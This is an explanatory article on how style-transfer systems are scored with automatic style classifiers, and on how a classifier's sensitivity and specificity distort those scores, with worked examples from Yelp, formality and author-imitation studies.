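# Judging style transfer with imperfect classifiers: how the score is made, how classifier error distorts it, and what to do about it

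## What style transfer is and why classifiers judge it

Text style transfer is the task of rewriting a text in a chosen style while keeping its other content the same. The style may be formal, polite, simple or inoffensive, or that of a particular author. People have long done this by hand, and research on training neural networks to do it took off in 2017. Proposed uses include writing assistants, chatbots with a consistent persona, plain-language versions of medical texts and software that removes insults from online comments.

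*Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates formality transfer by rewriting "Come and sit!" as "Please consider taking a seat." Sentiment transfer changes a negative opinion to a positive one, or the reverse. The system in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) turned the restaurant comment "consistently slow" into "consistently fast". Detoxification removes abuse and keeps the point. In an invented example, "That idea is idiotic" might become "I don't think that idea works".

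*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) defines style transfer as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of an output t′ given a desired style s and an input t. The output must also relate to the input sentence, whereas a program that simply generates polite sentences only has to match the style.

### What counts as style

Linguists usually take style to be the manner in which a writer expresses a meaning, and content to be the meaning. Most work on neural networks uses a looser, data-driven definition, which Jin and colleagues set out. Given two collections of text (corpora) with different labels, content is whatever the two have in common and style is whatever differs between them. This definition is practical because a neural network needs many examples of a style, and few styles have a large hand-annotated corpus.

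The best-known example is the Yelp corpus of restaurant reviews that Shen and colleagues prepared. They counted reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative, and gave every sentence the label of the review it came from. They call this "clearly an oversimplification", because many sentences in a negative review only give background. To reduce labeling errors, they dropped reviews of more than ten sentences and then sentences of more than fifteen words, which left about 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences.

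Sentiment became the most popular task in the field, although it is a doubtful case of style. Slow service and fast service are different facts about a restaurant. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Text Style Transfer*, concede that one could argue that sentiment transfer changes a sentence's meaning. Jin and colleagues class sentiment as a content-related attribute but still include it in their survey, as nearly everyone does. If two corpora also differ in topic or proper names, the definition counts those differences as style too.

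### Three things to judge

A good output must be in the target style, keep the rest of the content and read as fluent language. The field uses these three criteria under varying names, and *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) organises its survey of human evaluation in 97 papers around them.

No single criterion is enough to judge style transfer. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017) observe in *Style Transfer in Text* that a model can easily reach 100% on style by generating only words of the target style. Copying the input unchanged preserves the content perfectly but fails on style. Real outputs often fall in between. For example, the system of Shen and colleagues rewrote "i love the ladies here!" as "i hate the doctor here!", which has the requested sentiment but changes "the ladies" to "the doctor".

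Researchers generally measure the three separately. For content preservation, they compute the similarity between input and output, often as word overlap. For fluency, they use perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. For style, they use a classifier.

### Why there is no answer key

In machine translation, researchers can compare a system's output with a professional translation. The equivalent for style transfer would be a parallel corpus, in which each text is paired with a rewrite in the other style. Such corpora are scarce because, as Troiano and colleagues note, writers hardly ever produce the same content in different styles.

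The styles that do have parallel data tend to have it because of special circumstances. Publishers put modern versions of Shakespeare's plays online because students struggle with the originals, and *Paraphrasing for Style* (Xu, Ritter and colleagues, 2012) aligned some 21,000 sentence pairs from one such site. For formality, crowd workers rewrote about 50,000 informal sentences from Yahoo Answers. Parallel test sets now exist for detoxification, but the main corpora for politeness, political slant and sentiment are non-parallel.

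Even where references exist, a correct rewrite need not resemble them. "Please consider taking a seat", "Do sit down" and "You are welcome to be seated" are all acceptable formal versions of one invitation, but they share few words. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) raise this as an objection to reference-based scoring in general in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*.

In *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, Pang (2019) used BLEU, a standard measure of overlap in word sequences, to score several systems against references that crowd workers had written for 1,000 Yelp sentences. The best system scored 22.5, while the unchanged original sentences scored 31.4. A rewrite of a short review shares most of its words with the original, so a copy of the original overlaps heavily with the reference even though it has the wrong sentiment.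 A style classifier put only 2.4% of the unchanged sentences in the target style, the lowest figure in the comparison.

Xu and colleagues had found something similar for Shakespeare. Two of them rated 100 lines from *Romeo and Juliet* for style, and the correlation between BLEU and their ratings was 0.07 for one annotator and 0.06 for the other, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A simple classifier reached 0.47 with both. That correlation is modest and comes from one play and two raters who were also the researchers, but it is clearly higher than BLEU's. A classifier also needs no references, only labelled text in each of the two styles.

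### What a classifier is

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of several categories, here usually two. It learns its rules from examples that already have a label, such as "formal" or "informal", instead of having them written by hand.

The one that Xu and colleagues used, logistic regression, is simple enough to write down. It records which words and short word sequences a sentence contains, gives each a weight, adds the weights up and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

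P(target style | sentence) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·f))

Here f is the list of word sequences present in the sentence, θ is the list of weights, and θ·f is the sum of the weights that apply. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A word like "thou", common in the plays and rare in the modern versions, would get a large positive weight. Later classifiers such as TextCNN and BERT are neural networks that learn which features of a text to use, but they are also trained on labelled text and output a score for each category. A cut-off, commonly 0.5, converts the score into a label.

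To find out how good a classifier is, researchers divide the labelled text into three parts. They train the classifier on the training data and use the validation data (or development data) to choose among versions and settings. They don't use the test data until the end, because the classifier may have memorised the training data and they may have tuned it to suit the validation data. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a corpus of sentences from film reviews, has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing.

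The usual summary of the test is accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Jin and colleagues say that style classifiers usually report accuracies above 80% or 90%. That figure lumps two kinds of error together, and for a judge of style transfer it is important to keep them apart. Suppose that 100 texts truly are in the target style and 100 are not, and that a classifier judges them like this:

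| | Judge accepts the text as target style | Judge rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Text truly in the target style | 90 (correct) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Text truly not in the target style | 20 (false positives) | 80 (correct) |

Sensitivity is the share of texts truly in the target style that the judge accepts, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of texts truly not in the target style that the judge rejects, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the judge labels correctly, here 170 out of 200, or 85%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 1.00 would have the same accuracy on these texts, but it would reject 30% of successful rewrites and accept no failed ones.

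A classifier's sensitivity and specificity swap values when the direction of transfer is reversed. If a classifier recognises 95% of positive sentences and 85% of negative ones, its sensitivity is 0.95 when the task is to make reviews positive and 0.85 when the task is to make them negative.

"Truly" also needs a definition. For system outputs, the sensible definition is the label people would give under a stated procedure, with instructions and a rule for settling disagreements. The labels in a corpus may come from something else, such as star ratings on Yelp.

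### How the classifier became the judge

Xu and colleagues proposed judging style transfer with a classifier in 2012, after testing the method against human ratings. The practice spread from two 2017 papers. In one of them, *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) built a model that generates short sentences with a requested sentiment. This task is closely related to style transfer, but the model did not rewrite a given input. They generated 30,000 sentences and labelled them with a ready-made sentiment classifier that was 90% accurate on the Stanford corpus's test sentences. The score was the percentage of sentences whose predicted sentiment matched the request. Their model scored 85.1% when trained on the full set of labelled sentences, and an earlier method scored 82.2%.

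Shen and colleagues also used a classifier to judge rewritten sentences, a TextCNN with 97.4% accuracy on their Yelp data. They took the idea from research on images, where pre-trained models were already used to judge the output of other models. According to Pang, classification accuracy was the only automatic measure at this stage. That is not quite true of Hu, Yang and colleagues, who also checked whether their generated sentences were useful for training new classifiers.

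Within months, Fu and colleagues criticized Shen and colleagues for measuring only classification accuracy. They proposed adding a measure of content preservation, but still used a classifier to judge style.

In *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023) reviewed 89 papers from leading conferences and journals. Of these, 77 measured style automatically, most commonly with a TextCNN or fastText classifier, and 21 had no human evaluation. In 2025, Pauli and colleagues still described a trained classifier as the "de facto" approach to measuring style. *RT-SFT* (2026), which covers medical, Shakespearean, formal and detoxified text, uses a BERT-based classifier for each.

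### A fallible model in place of the truth

Style accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that the classifier assigns to the target style. Readers want to know the true transfer rate, the share that people would say has the target style. The two are equal only if the classifier makes no mistakes on those outputs or if its false positives and false negatives are equal in number. Reporting style accuracy as the success rate assumes that one of these conditions holds.

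Early results already gave reason to doubt the classifier's scores. Shen and colleagues also asked people to label the sentiment of outputs for 500 randomly chosen test sentences. Their own system scored 78.4% with the classifier and 62.6% with people. The model of Hu, Yang and colleagues, which they ran for comparison, scored 83.5% and 70.8%. If the classifier had misjudged only 2.6% of the outputs, as its accuracy on Yelp sentences would suggest, each system's two scores would have differed by at most 2.6 points, apart from sampling error. They differed by about 16 and 13 points. Part of the gap is probably due to people being able to answer "neither" when an output was neutral or nonsensical, while the classifier had to choose positive or negative, but the score is still wrong when it counts a nonsensical sentence as a success.

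The same difficulty appears in *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), which uses a classifier to judge how well language models imitate Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. The classifier's accuracy was between 94.7% and 100% on held-out passages by the three novelists, but it picked the intended author for about 66% of the imitations. Perhaps a third of the imitations were poor, or perhaps the classifier is less reliable on machine-written prose than on the novels it was trained on. The score alone cannot separate these two explanations.

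A few researchers now account for the classifier's errors when they interpret the score. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) studies how to imitate individual authors' styles in research abstracts. Its classifier identifies the right author for 53.2% of genuine held-out abstracts, compared with 0.5% by guessing, and the paper treats 53.2%, rather than 100%, as the ceiling for any system. This is a clear improvement on the usual practice, though a system could in principle exceed that ceiling by exaggerating the features the classifier relies on.

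## How a style accuracy score is computed

Fu and colleagues wrote style accuracy as a formula in 2017 and called it transfer strength:

transfer strength = N_right / N_total

N_total is the number of outputs, and N_right is the number that the classifier accepts. Producing the score takes six steps:

1. Choose a collection of labelled text for each style.
2. Train a classifier on most of that text.
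3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the text kept back.
4. Freeze the classifier, so that nothing changes its weights from then on.
5. Run it on every output of the system.
6. Divide the number of accepted outputs by the total.

### Choosing the data and the classifier

The classifier can learn from the same text as the style transfer system or from separate text. Fu and colleagues used the same data split for both models, which lets both learn from all the available training text and helps when labelled text is scarce. *RT-SFT* trains its classifiers on held-out text instead. This uses up labelled text, but it lowers the risk that the system and the classifier learn the same accidental patterns, which would inflate the score.

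The choice of classifier is a trade-off between speed and ability. fastText averages numerical representations of the words in a sentence and feeds the average to a linear classifier, so it trains very quickly but largely ignores word order. TextCNN processes several neighbouring words at a time, so it can learn that "not good" differs from "good". RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, has already been trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, and researchers then fine-tune it on the labelled examples. It is slower but a sensible choice when there are few labelled examples or the style depends on sentence structure. XLM-R is a version of RoBERTa for 100 languages.

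A multilingual model is sometimes the only option when a language has no large style-labelled corpus. *Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings* (Krishna, Nathani and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned multilingual models on English examples of formality and applied them directly to Indian languages. To test the models, crowd workers marked the more formal sentence in 1,000 pairs in each of four languages. XLM-R reached 75% to 82% accuracy. For Hindi, the paper used a variant with a small language-specific module, which reached 81%. These figures are lower than most in the field, but the test was more relevant than most because one sentence in each pair came from a style transfer system.

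An ordinary classifier can't score imitations of an author who wasn't in its training data. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* instead compares each output with example abstracts and assigns it to the author most common among the three nearest. Researchers can add a new author with three examples and no retraining.

### What accuracy the judges reach

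Several papers report their style classifier's accuracy on held-out text. *Domain Adaptive Text Style Transfer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses TextCNN classifiers trained for four corpora. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) and *ST²* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) also use TextCNN, while *So Different Yet So Alike! Constrained Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2022) uses fastText. *Probing the Limits of Stylistic Alignment in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a classifier for image captions that takes both the picture and the caption as input.

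| Source | Classifier | Held-out text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | LSTM | Titles of papers and news stories | 98.8% |
| | | Amazon reviews, sentiment | 84.8% |
| Li and colleagues | TextCNN | Yelp, sentiment | 97.6% |
| | | Amazon reviews, sentiment | 81.0% |
| | | Yahoo questions, sentiment | 99.4% |
| | | Enron emails, formality | 87.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | TextCNN | Yelp, sentiment | 95% |
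| | | Yahoo Answers (GYAFC), formality | 89% |
| Chen and Zhu | TextCNN | Seven standard corpora as a group | 80% |
| | | Literary translations, by translator | 77% |
| Kashyap and colleagues | fastText | Yelp, sentiment | 97.9% |
| | | IMDb film reviews, sentiment | 96.9% |
| | | US politicians' Facebook posts, party | 97.1% |
| *Probing the Limits of Stylistic Alignment in Vision-Language Models* | Small network on image and text features | New Yorker captions | 90.1% |
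| *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* | Author classifier | Passages by three French novelists | 94.7% to 100% |
| *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* | Nearest neighbours | Research abstracts, by author | 53.2% |

Classifier accuracy seems to depend more on the corpus than on the type of classifier. Three papers using two different designs report accuracies between 95% and 97.9% on Yelp, but Li and colleagues' TextCNN falls from 97.6% there to 81.0% on Amazon reviews. Fu and colleagues had similar trouble with Amazon reviews and suspected that some of the sentences express no clear sentiment, so some of the error may come from the labels.

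Some styles are hard for classifiers to recognise accurately. *TSM-Bench* (2026), which studies machine-generated text in Wikipedia editing, fine-tuned classifiers to recognise edits that make an article more neutral. It reports satisfactory results for English and Portuguese sentences but low accuracy for English paragraphs and Vietnamese sentences, and none of the remedies it tried helped significantly. Chen and Zhu call their classifier a "reasonable evaluator", although with an accuracy of 77% to 80% it mislabels at least one text in five.

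*Probing the Limits of Stylistic Alignment in Vision-Language Models* also gives figures that separate false positives from false negatives. Its New Yorker classifier has a recall (sensitivity) of 96.2% and a precision of 85.7%, meaning that 85.7% of the captions it accepts are in the target style. Together with the accuracy of 90.1%, these figures imply a specificity of about 84%, so the classifier accepts nearly every caption in the target style but also about one in six of the others.

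### Running the classifier and counting

Researchers freeze the classifier's weights so that the same classifier scores every system. If the weights changed between two runs, a higher score could come from the classifier instead of the system.

Researchers also have to set a threshold for accepting an output. The usual choice, which Fu and colleagues also made, is 0.5. This is natural when the two styles are equally common in training and both kinds of error are equally bad. A higher threshold would reject more failed rewrites but also more successful ones. Researchers should fix the threshold before they see any system's results. Chen and Zhu describe transfer accuracy as the score that the classifier outputs. If they mean an average of probabilities, their measure differs from the share of accepted outputs, even though it has the same name.

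When a system works in both directions, researchers can pool the outputs or score each direction separately. Pooling gives a single number from a larger sample, but it can hide large differences. A system that succeeds on 95% of negative-to-positive rewrites and 75% of positive-to-negative ones scores 85% if the two groups are equal in size. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French*, the pooled score of 66.4% combines 72.2% for imitations of Céline and 60.1% for imitations of Proust. Separate scores are better because the classifier's error rates usually differ between styles too.

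Small test sets make small differences meaningless. *RT-SFT* does not interpret differences below two percentage points, but its detoxification test set has only 150 sentences, so a two-point difference is just three sentences.

### Absolute and relative accuracy

Krishna and colleagues distinguish two ways to count a success. Absolute accuracy, the usual measure, counts an output if the classifier scores it above 0.5 for the target style. Relative accuracy counts an output if it scores higher than its input. For example, if a classifier gives an informal sentence a formality score of 0.10 and the rewrite 0.35, the rewrite succeeds by the relative measure but fails by the absolute one.

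The two measures can give very different scores. Their best system for Hindi moved the sentence in the right direction 89.7% of the time (relative accuracy) but across the classifier's boundary only 34.0% of the time (absolute accuracy). The choice of measure can also change how systems rank. Another of their systems, trained on paraphrases, had higher relative accuracy than one that translates the sentence into English and back (82.4% vs. 76.3%) but lower absolute accuracy (31.0% vs. 33.1%).

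Relative accuracy does not depend on where the classifier's decision boundary lies, which is useful when a classifier trained on English scores Hindi text. It also does not count copies as successes, since a copy gets the same score as its input. The Universal Rewriter, an earlier system, had a relative accuracy of 45.8% on Hindi. It could not have exceeded 54.6%, because the system copied 45.4% of the inputs word for word.

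But relative accuracy counts a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 as a full success, and a system that reworded sentences at random might raise the score about half the time. A reader who wants to know whether the outputs are formal needs absolute accuracy, because relative accuracy shows only whether they are more formal than the inputs, which is also what Krishna and colleagues asked their human judges. When the two measures differ as much as they do for Hindi, a paper should report both.

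### A worked example from Yelp

Pang compares BLEU with style accuracy for eleven sets of outputs on 1,000 Yelp sentences, half negative and half positive. Where a name appears twice, the outputs come from different stopping points in training.

| System | Style accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Delete/Retrieve | 90.9% | 12.6 |
| Language model with classifier | 90.0% | 22.3 |
| Autoencoder with added losses | 89.7% | 16.3 |
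| Template | 86.7% | 18.0 |
| Language model | 85.4% | 13.4 |
| Autoencoder with added losses | 84.3% | 22.5 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder, as in Shen and colleagues | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Multi-decoder | 79.2% | 7.6 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder, variant | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Multi-decoder | 52.5% | 11.2 |
| Style embedding | 9.5% | 15.4 |
| Untouched inputs | 2.4% | 31.4 |

The bottom row is for untouched inputs. These are still in their old style, so the classifier is wrong whenever it accepts one. It accepted 24 of 1,000. Because the test covers both directions, 2.4% is the classifier's error rate on these inputs, which matches the 97.6% accuracy Li and colleagues report for their own Yelp classifier.

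The classifier accepted the most outputs, 909, from Delete/Retrieve, which removes the sentiment words from a sentence and generates a new one around what is left. The next two sets had only nine and twelve fewer accepted sentences, and a different sample of reviews could easily reverse the order. The BLEU scores differ more, at 22.3 for the language model with a classifier and 12.6 for Delete/Retrieve, so the language model is probably the better system overall. Accuracy also depends heavily on the stopping point. The multi-decoder model scored 52.5% at one point and 79.2% at another.

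Other papers have scored some of these systems on Yelp with their own classifiers. Delete/Retrieve gets 89.0% from Luo and colleagues and 90.6% from Li and colleagues, both close to Pang's figure. The cross-aligned autoencoder gets 75.3% and 85.0% from the same two groups, respectively. Because the Delete/Retrieve scores are so close, the larger gap for the autoencoder may come mostly from differences in how each group trained it or when they stopped training. Publishing the outputs and the frozen classifier would settle such questions.

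### Untouched inputs and human references

A score such as 64% is hard to interpret on its own, because the lowest practical score is rarely 0% and the highest is rarely 100%. Two extra rows in the results table help to estimate these limits, and both can be computed with only the classifier already in use.

The row for untouched inputs gives the score of a system that changes nothing. In *RT-SFT*, that score is 0.9% for Shakespearean English and 1.2% for detoxification, but 10.7% for medical text and 14.9% for formality. The paper's best formality score, 64.4%, is therefore about 50 points above this baseline. Fu and colleagues had no such row, but their autoencoder mostly reproduced its input. It scored between 1.4% and 3.5% on titles and noticeably more on reviews, so they called the measure less reliable for reviews.

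Some tasks have no input to copy, so they need a different baseline. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* generates abstracts from outlines, and its baseline is abstracts written without information about the author. The classifier attributes 31.0% of these to the right author, presumably because authors tend to return to the same topics. The best imitations score 49.8%, which is most of the way from the baseline to the 53.2% for real abstracts, though it would look poor on a scale from 0 to 100.

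The row for human references gives the style accuracy of rewrites by people. Pang's table lacks this row, although the references were available. Luo and colleagues include it. Surprisingly, human rewrites score 74.0% on Yelp, below eight of the eleven systems. On formality they score 84.3%, below only one system. That system, which also has the highest Yelp score at 96.0%, retrieves a similar sentence from the target-style training data instead of rewriting the input. Its outputs are therefore genuine target-style sentences, but its BLEU score on Yelp is 2.9.

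Luo and colleagues suggest that human rewrites sometimes change only a few words, which can mislead the classifier. Alternatively, some of the crowd workers' rewrites may not have changed the sentiment. A comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that classifier error is the more likely explanation. They asked people whether a human's Yelp rewrite or one from a system with a style accuracy of 92.6% had the better style. People preferred the human rewrite in 63.6% of cases and the system's in 17.9%. If the human references are mostly sound, the classifier recognises only about three quarters of good rewrites on Yelp, and a system that scores 90% is not better than people at changing sentiment.

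If there are no human rewrites, researchers can use genuine target-style text for the upper row. This is a weaker substitute because, on Yelp, the classifier that gave human rewrites a score of 74.0% was 95% accurate on the corpus itself. *RT-SFT* treats its own best scores as the ceiling, which is weaker still, since a better system might exceed them.

### The same method for pictures

Image researchers use the same procedure to judge photographs that a system has repainted in an artist's style. Sanakoyeu, Kotovenko and colleagues (2018), in *A Style-Aware Content Loss for Real-time HD Style Transfer*, trained an image classifier to tell apart 624 painters from the WikiArt collection. They then produced 300 stylised images for each of 18 painters and measured the fraction that the classifier attributed to the intended painter, which they called the deception rate.

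Their own system scored 39.3%, and the next best scored 14.7%. The two baselines were 0.2% for untouched photographs, about what guessing among 624 painters would give, and 61.6% for real paintings held out of training. Their system therefore scored nearly two thirds as high as real paintings.

Three art historians compared the same methods by choosing the most convincing image from each group. They also ranked the new system first, with 49.5% of their choices, but ranked some of the other methods differently from the classifier. CycleGAN had a deception rate of 13.9% and received 4.4% of the historians' choices, while a patch-based method had a deception rate of 4.0% and received 13.2%.

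Later papers kept the measure. *A Content Transformation Block For Image Style Transfer* (2020) again includes a row for plain photographs. *Rethinking Style Transfer* (2021) reports deception rates, averaged over eight styles, of 58.8% for its own system, 68.7% for real paintings and 0.2% for photographs. It notes that a high deception rate does not show that an image is plausible, and adds a test in which people tried to pick out real paintings and took the system's images for real 26.8% of the time.

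Deception rates from different papers are not directly comparable. The optimisation method of Gatys and colleagues, an early neural approach to image style transfer, scored 14.7% in the 2018 paper and 38.9% in the 2021 one, although the score for real paintings rose by only about seven points.

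## How classifier error changes the score

A judge's sensitivity and specificity determine the average style accuracy it gives a system with a given true transfer rate. Epidemiologists need the same arithmetic, because errors in medical tests can make the share of people who test positive differ from the share who are ill. *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence* (Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie, 2022) simulated a disease that affects 20% of a population. With a test of about 93% sensitivity and 90% specificity, an average of 27% tested positive.

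### The relation between the true rate and the score

Suppose that a system produces 1,000 outputs and that people would say 600 of them have the target style. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, so on average it gives these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in the target style | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Truly not in the target style | 120 | 280 | 400 |
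| All outputs | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The true transfer rate is 60%, but the style accuracy is 66%. The judge misses 60 good outputs and accepts 120 bad ones, so it overcounts successful transfers by 60.

To turn the table into a formula, let θ be the true transfer rate (not the classifier's weights, as in the earlier formula), q1 the sensitivity, q0 the specificity and p the expected score. Good outputs make up a share θ of the total, and the judge accepts a fraction q1 of them. Bad outputs make up the remaining 1−θ, and the judge accepts a fraction 1−q0 of those. Adding the two groups gives

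p = θ·q1 + (1−θ)(1−q0)

In the example, this is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the same equation for large language models that grade other models' answers. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022) derives it for any metric that labels generated text as adequate or inadequate.

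Collecting the terms in θ shows that the relation is a straight line:

p = (1−q0) + (q0+q1−1)·θ

The slope, q0+q1−1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. The judge in the example has a J of 0.60, so its line is p = 0.30 + 0.60θ.

The ends of the line are the lowest and highest scores the judge gives on average. A system that changes nothing has a true rate of 0 and scores 1−q0, here 30%. A perfect system scores q1, here 90%. In a results table, the rows for untouched inputs and human references estimate these two limits.

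The upper limit explains why the retrieval system that Luo and colleagues tested scored 96.0% on Yelp. Its outputs are real target-style sentences, so its score should be close to the classifier's 95% accuracy on the corpus.

### When the score is too high and when it is too low

The score is right when the false positives and false negatives cancel out, which happens when (1−θ)(1−q0) = θ(1−q1). Solving for θ gives the crossover:

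θ = (1−q0) / (2−q0−q1)

With q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, the crossover is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. At that rate, 750 of 1,000 outputs are good. The judge wrongly rejects 75 of them and wrongly accepts 75 of the 250 bad ones, so its 150 mistakes cancel out and the score exactly equals the true rate.

The score is too high below the crossover because the judge has many bad outputs to accept by mistake. It is too low above the crossover because most outputs are good and most mistakes are wrongful rejections. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses these error rates to show that raw scores are too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones.

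The crossover depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. If the rates are equal, the crossover is 50%, and the judge underrates every system that succeeds more than half the time. On Yelp, that would probably include all but one of the eleven systems in Pang's comparison. If the judge's false-positive rate is higher than its false-negative rate, the crossover is above 50%. The New Yorker caption classifier, with a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of about 84%, has a crossover of about 81%, so it overrates any system whose true rate is lower than that.

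### Differences shrink

If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, the difference between their scores is J times the true difference. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) calls the judge a "linear filter" for this reason. With a J of 0.60, true rates of 80% and 60% become scores of 78% and 66%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 12.

Li and colleagues report accuracies of 97.6% on Yelp reviews and 81.0% on Amazon reviews for their sentiment classifiers. The table uses these figures to show how much classifier error can change the score, assuming that each classifier's sensitivity and specificity both equal its accuracy.

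| True transfer rate | Score with q0 = q1 = 0.976 | Score with q0 = q1 = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.6% | 81.0% |
| 90% | 88.1% | 74.8% |
| 80% | 78.6% | 68.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0% | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The judge with 97.6% accuracy distorts scores only slightly. It lowers the score of a system with a true rate of 90% by about two points and shrinks a ten-point lead to 9.5 points. The judge with 81% accuracy lowers the same system's score by about 15 points and shrinks the lead to 6.2 points.

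A system that succeeds equally often on both corpora would therefore score 13 points lower on Amazon. The gap would arise only because product reviews are harder to classify, but a reader might conclude that they are harder to rewrite.

The same problem arises within a single paper. *VAE based Text Style Transfer with Pivot Words Enhancement Learning* (2021) uses fastText classifiers with accuracies of 97.6% for sentiment, 85.75% for formality and 99.7% for code-switching (mixing two languages). If we again assume equal error rates, a true ten-point improvement would appear as about 9.5 points for sentiment, 7 for formality and 10 for code-switching.

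### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Von Däniken and colleagues note that a single accuracy figure describes both error rates only when sensitivity and specificity are equal. If a paper reports only accuracy, readers cannot check whether the two are equal.

Consider a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.81, and a strict judge with the two values swapped. On a test set with equal numbers of each style, both are 90% accurate. Now let them score a system with a true transfer rate of 90%:

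- lenient judge: 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.19 = 91.0%
- strict judge: 0.90 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 73.0%

Both judges have a J of 0.80, so their lines are parallel and their scores differ by 18 points at every true rate. If one paper used the lenient judge and another the strict one, the same system would score 18 points higher in the first paper, even though both papers reported a classifier accuracy of 90%.

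Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts in the test set. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain one. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and correctly passes 85% of the other responses, while the second catches 57% and correctly passes 92%. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because violations are rare and missing them lowers accuracy only slightly. But its J is lower, 0.49 against 0.61, so it shrinks true differences more.

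One recommendation is to choose judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J+1)/2, where J is Youden's J, and does not depend on the share of texts in each class. In 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy.

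Balanced accuracy is a good guide for ranking systems. Interpreting a single system's score requires both sensitivity and specificity, because the lenient and strict judges above have the same balanced accuracy but give the same system different scores.

### More outputs do not remove the bias

The scores so far have been averages. An actual score also varies by chance, because the test sentences are a sample of those the system might have to rewrite. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of such a score as √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of outputs. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 85% on 1,000 outputs, that is about ±2.2 points.

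This interval is too narrow if the outputs are related, for example when several sentences come from the same review. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

A larger test set reduces sampling error but not the bias. Suppose the 85% came from the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The true rate would then be about 91.7%, which is outside the interval of 82.8% to 87.2%. With 100,000 outputs, the interval would narrow to between 84.8% and 85.2%, but the true rate would still be about 91.7%.

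Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 outputs at 21 true rates, repeating each case 10,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions, but the interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

Habibzadeh and colleagues describe a case in Andorra, where 9.7% of 70,389 people tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. Because the sample was large, the interval was only 9.5% to 9.9%. A small validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 92% and its specificity at 100%. Correcting for the missed cases raises the estimate to 10.5%, which is outside the original interval.

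Shrinkage also makes sampling error matter more, because it reduces the difference between systems but doesn't reduce the noise as much. Von Däniken and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 automatic ratings per system, even a perfect judge cannot reliably separate systems less than about 4 points apart. If sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, the limit rises to about 11 points, because a J of 0.40 shrinks an 11-point difference to just over 4.

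### Scores above the judge's sensitivity

For any judge that does better than chance, the highest expected score is its sensitivity, q1. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, a score of 93% would imply a true transfer rate of 105%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, discuss such impossible results in epidemiology. They can arise because the assumed error rates are wrong or come from a group of people unlike those in the study. A small excess can also arise by chance.

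Li and colleagues report several style transfer scores above their classifiers' accuracy. Their own system scored 91.6% on formality in Enron emails, where the classifier was 87.0% accurate. These figures can both be right because the task was only to make informal sentences formal. The limit on the score is therefore the share of formal sentences that the classifier labels correctly, which may be higher than its overall accuracy.

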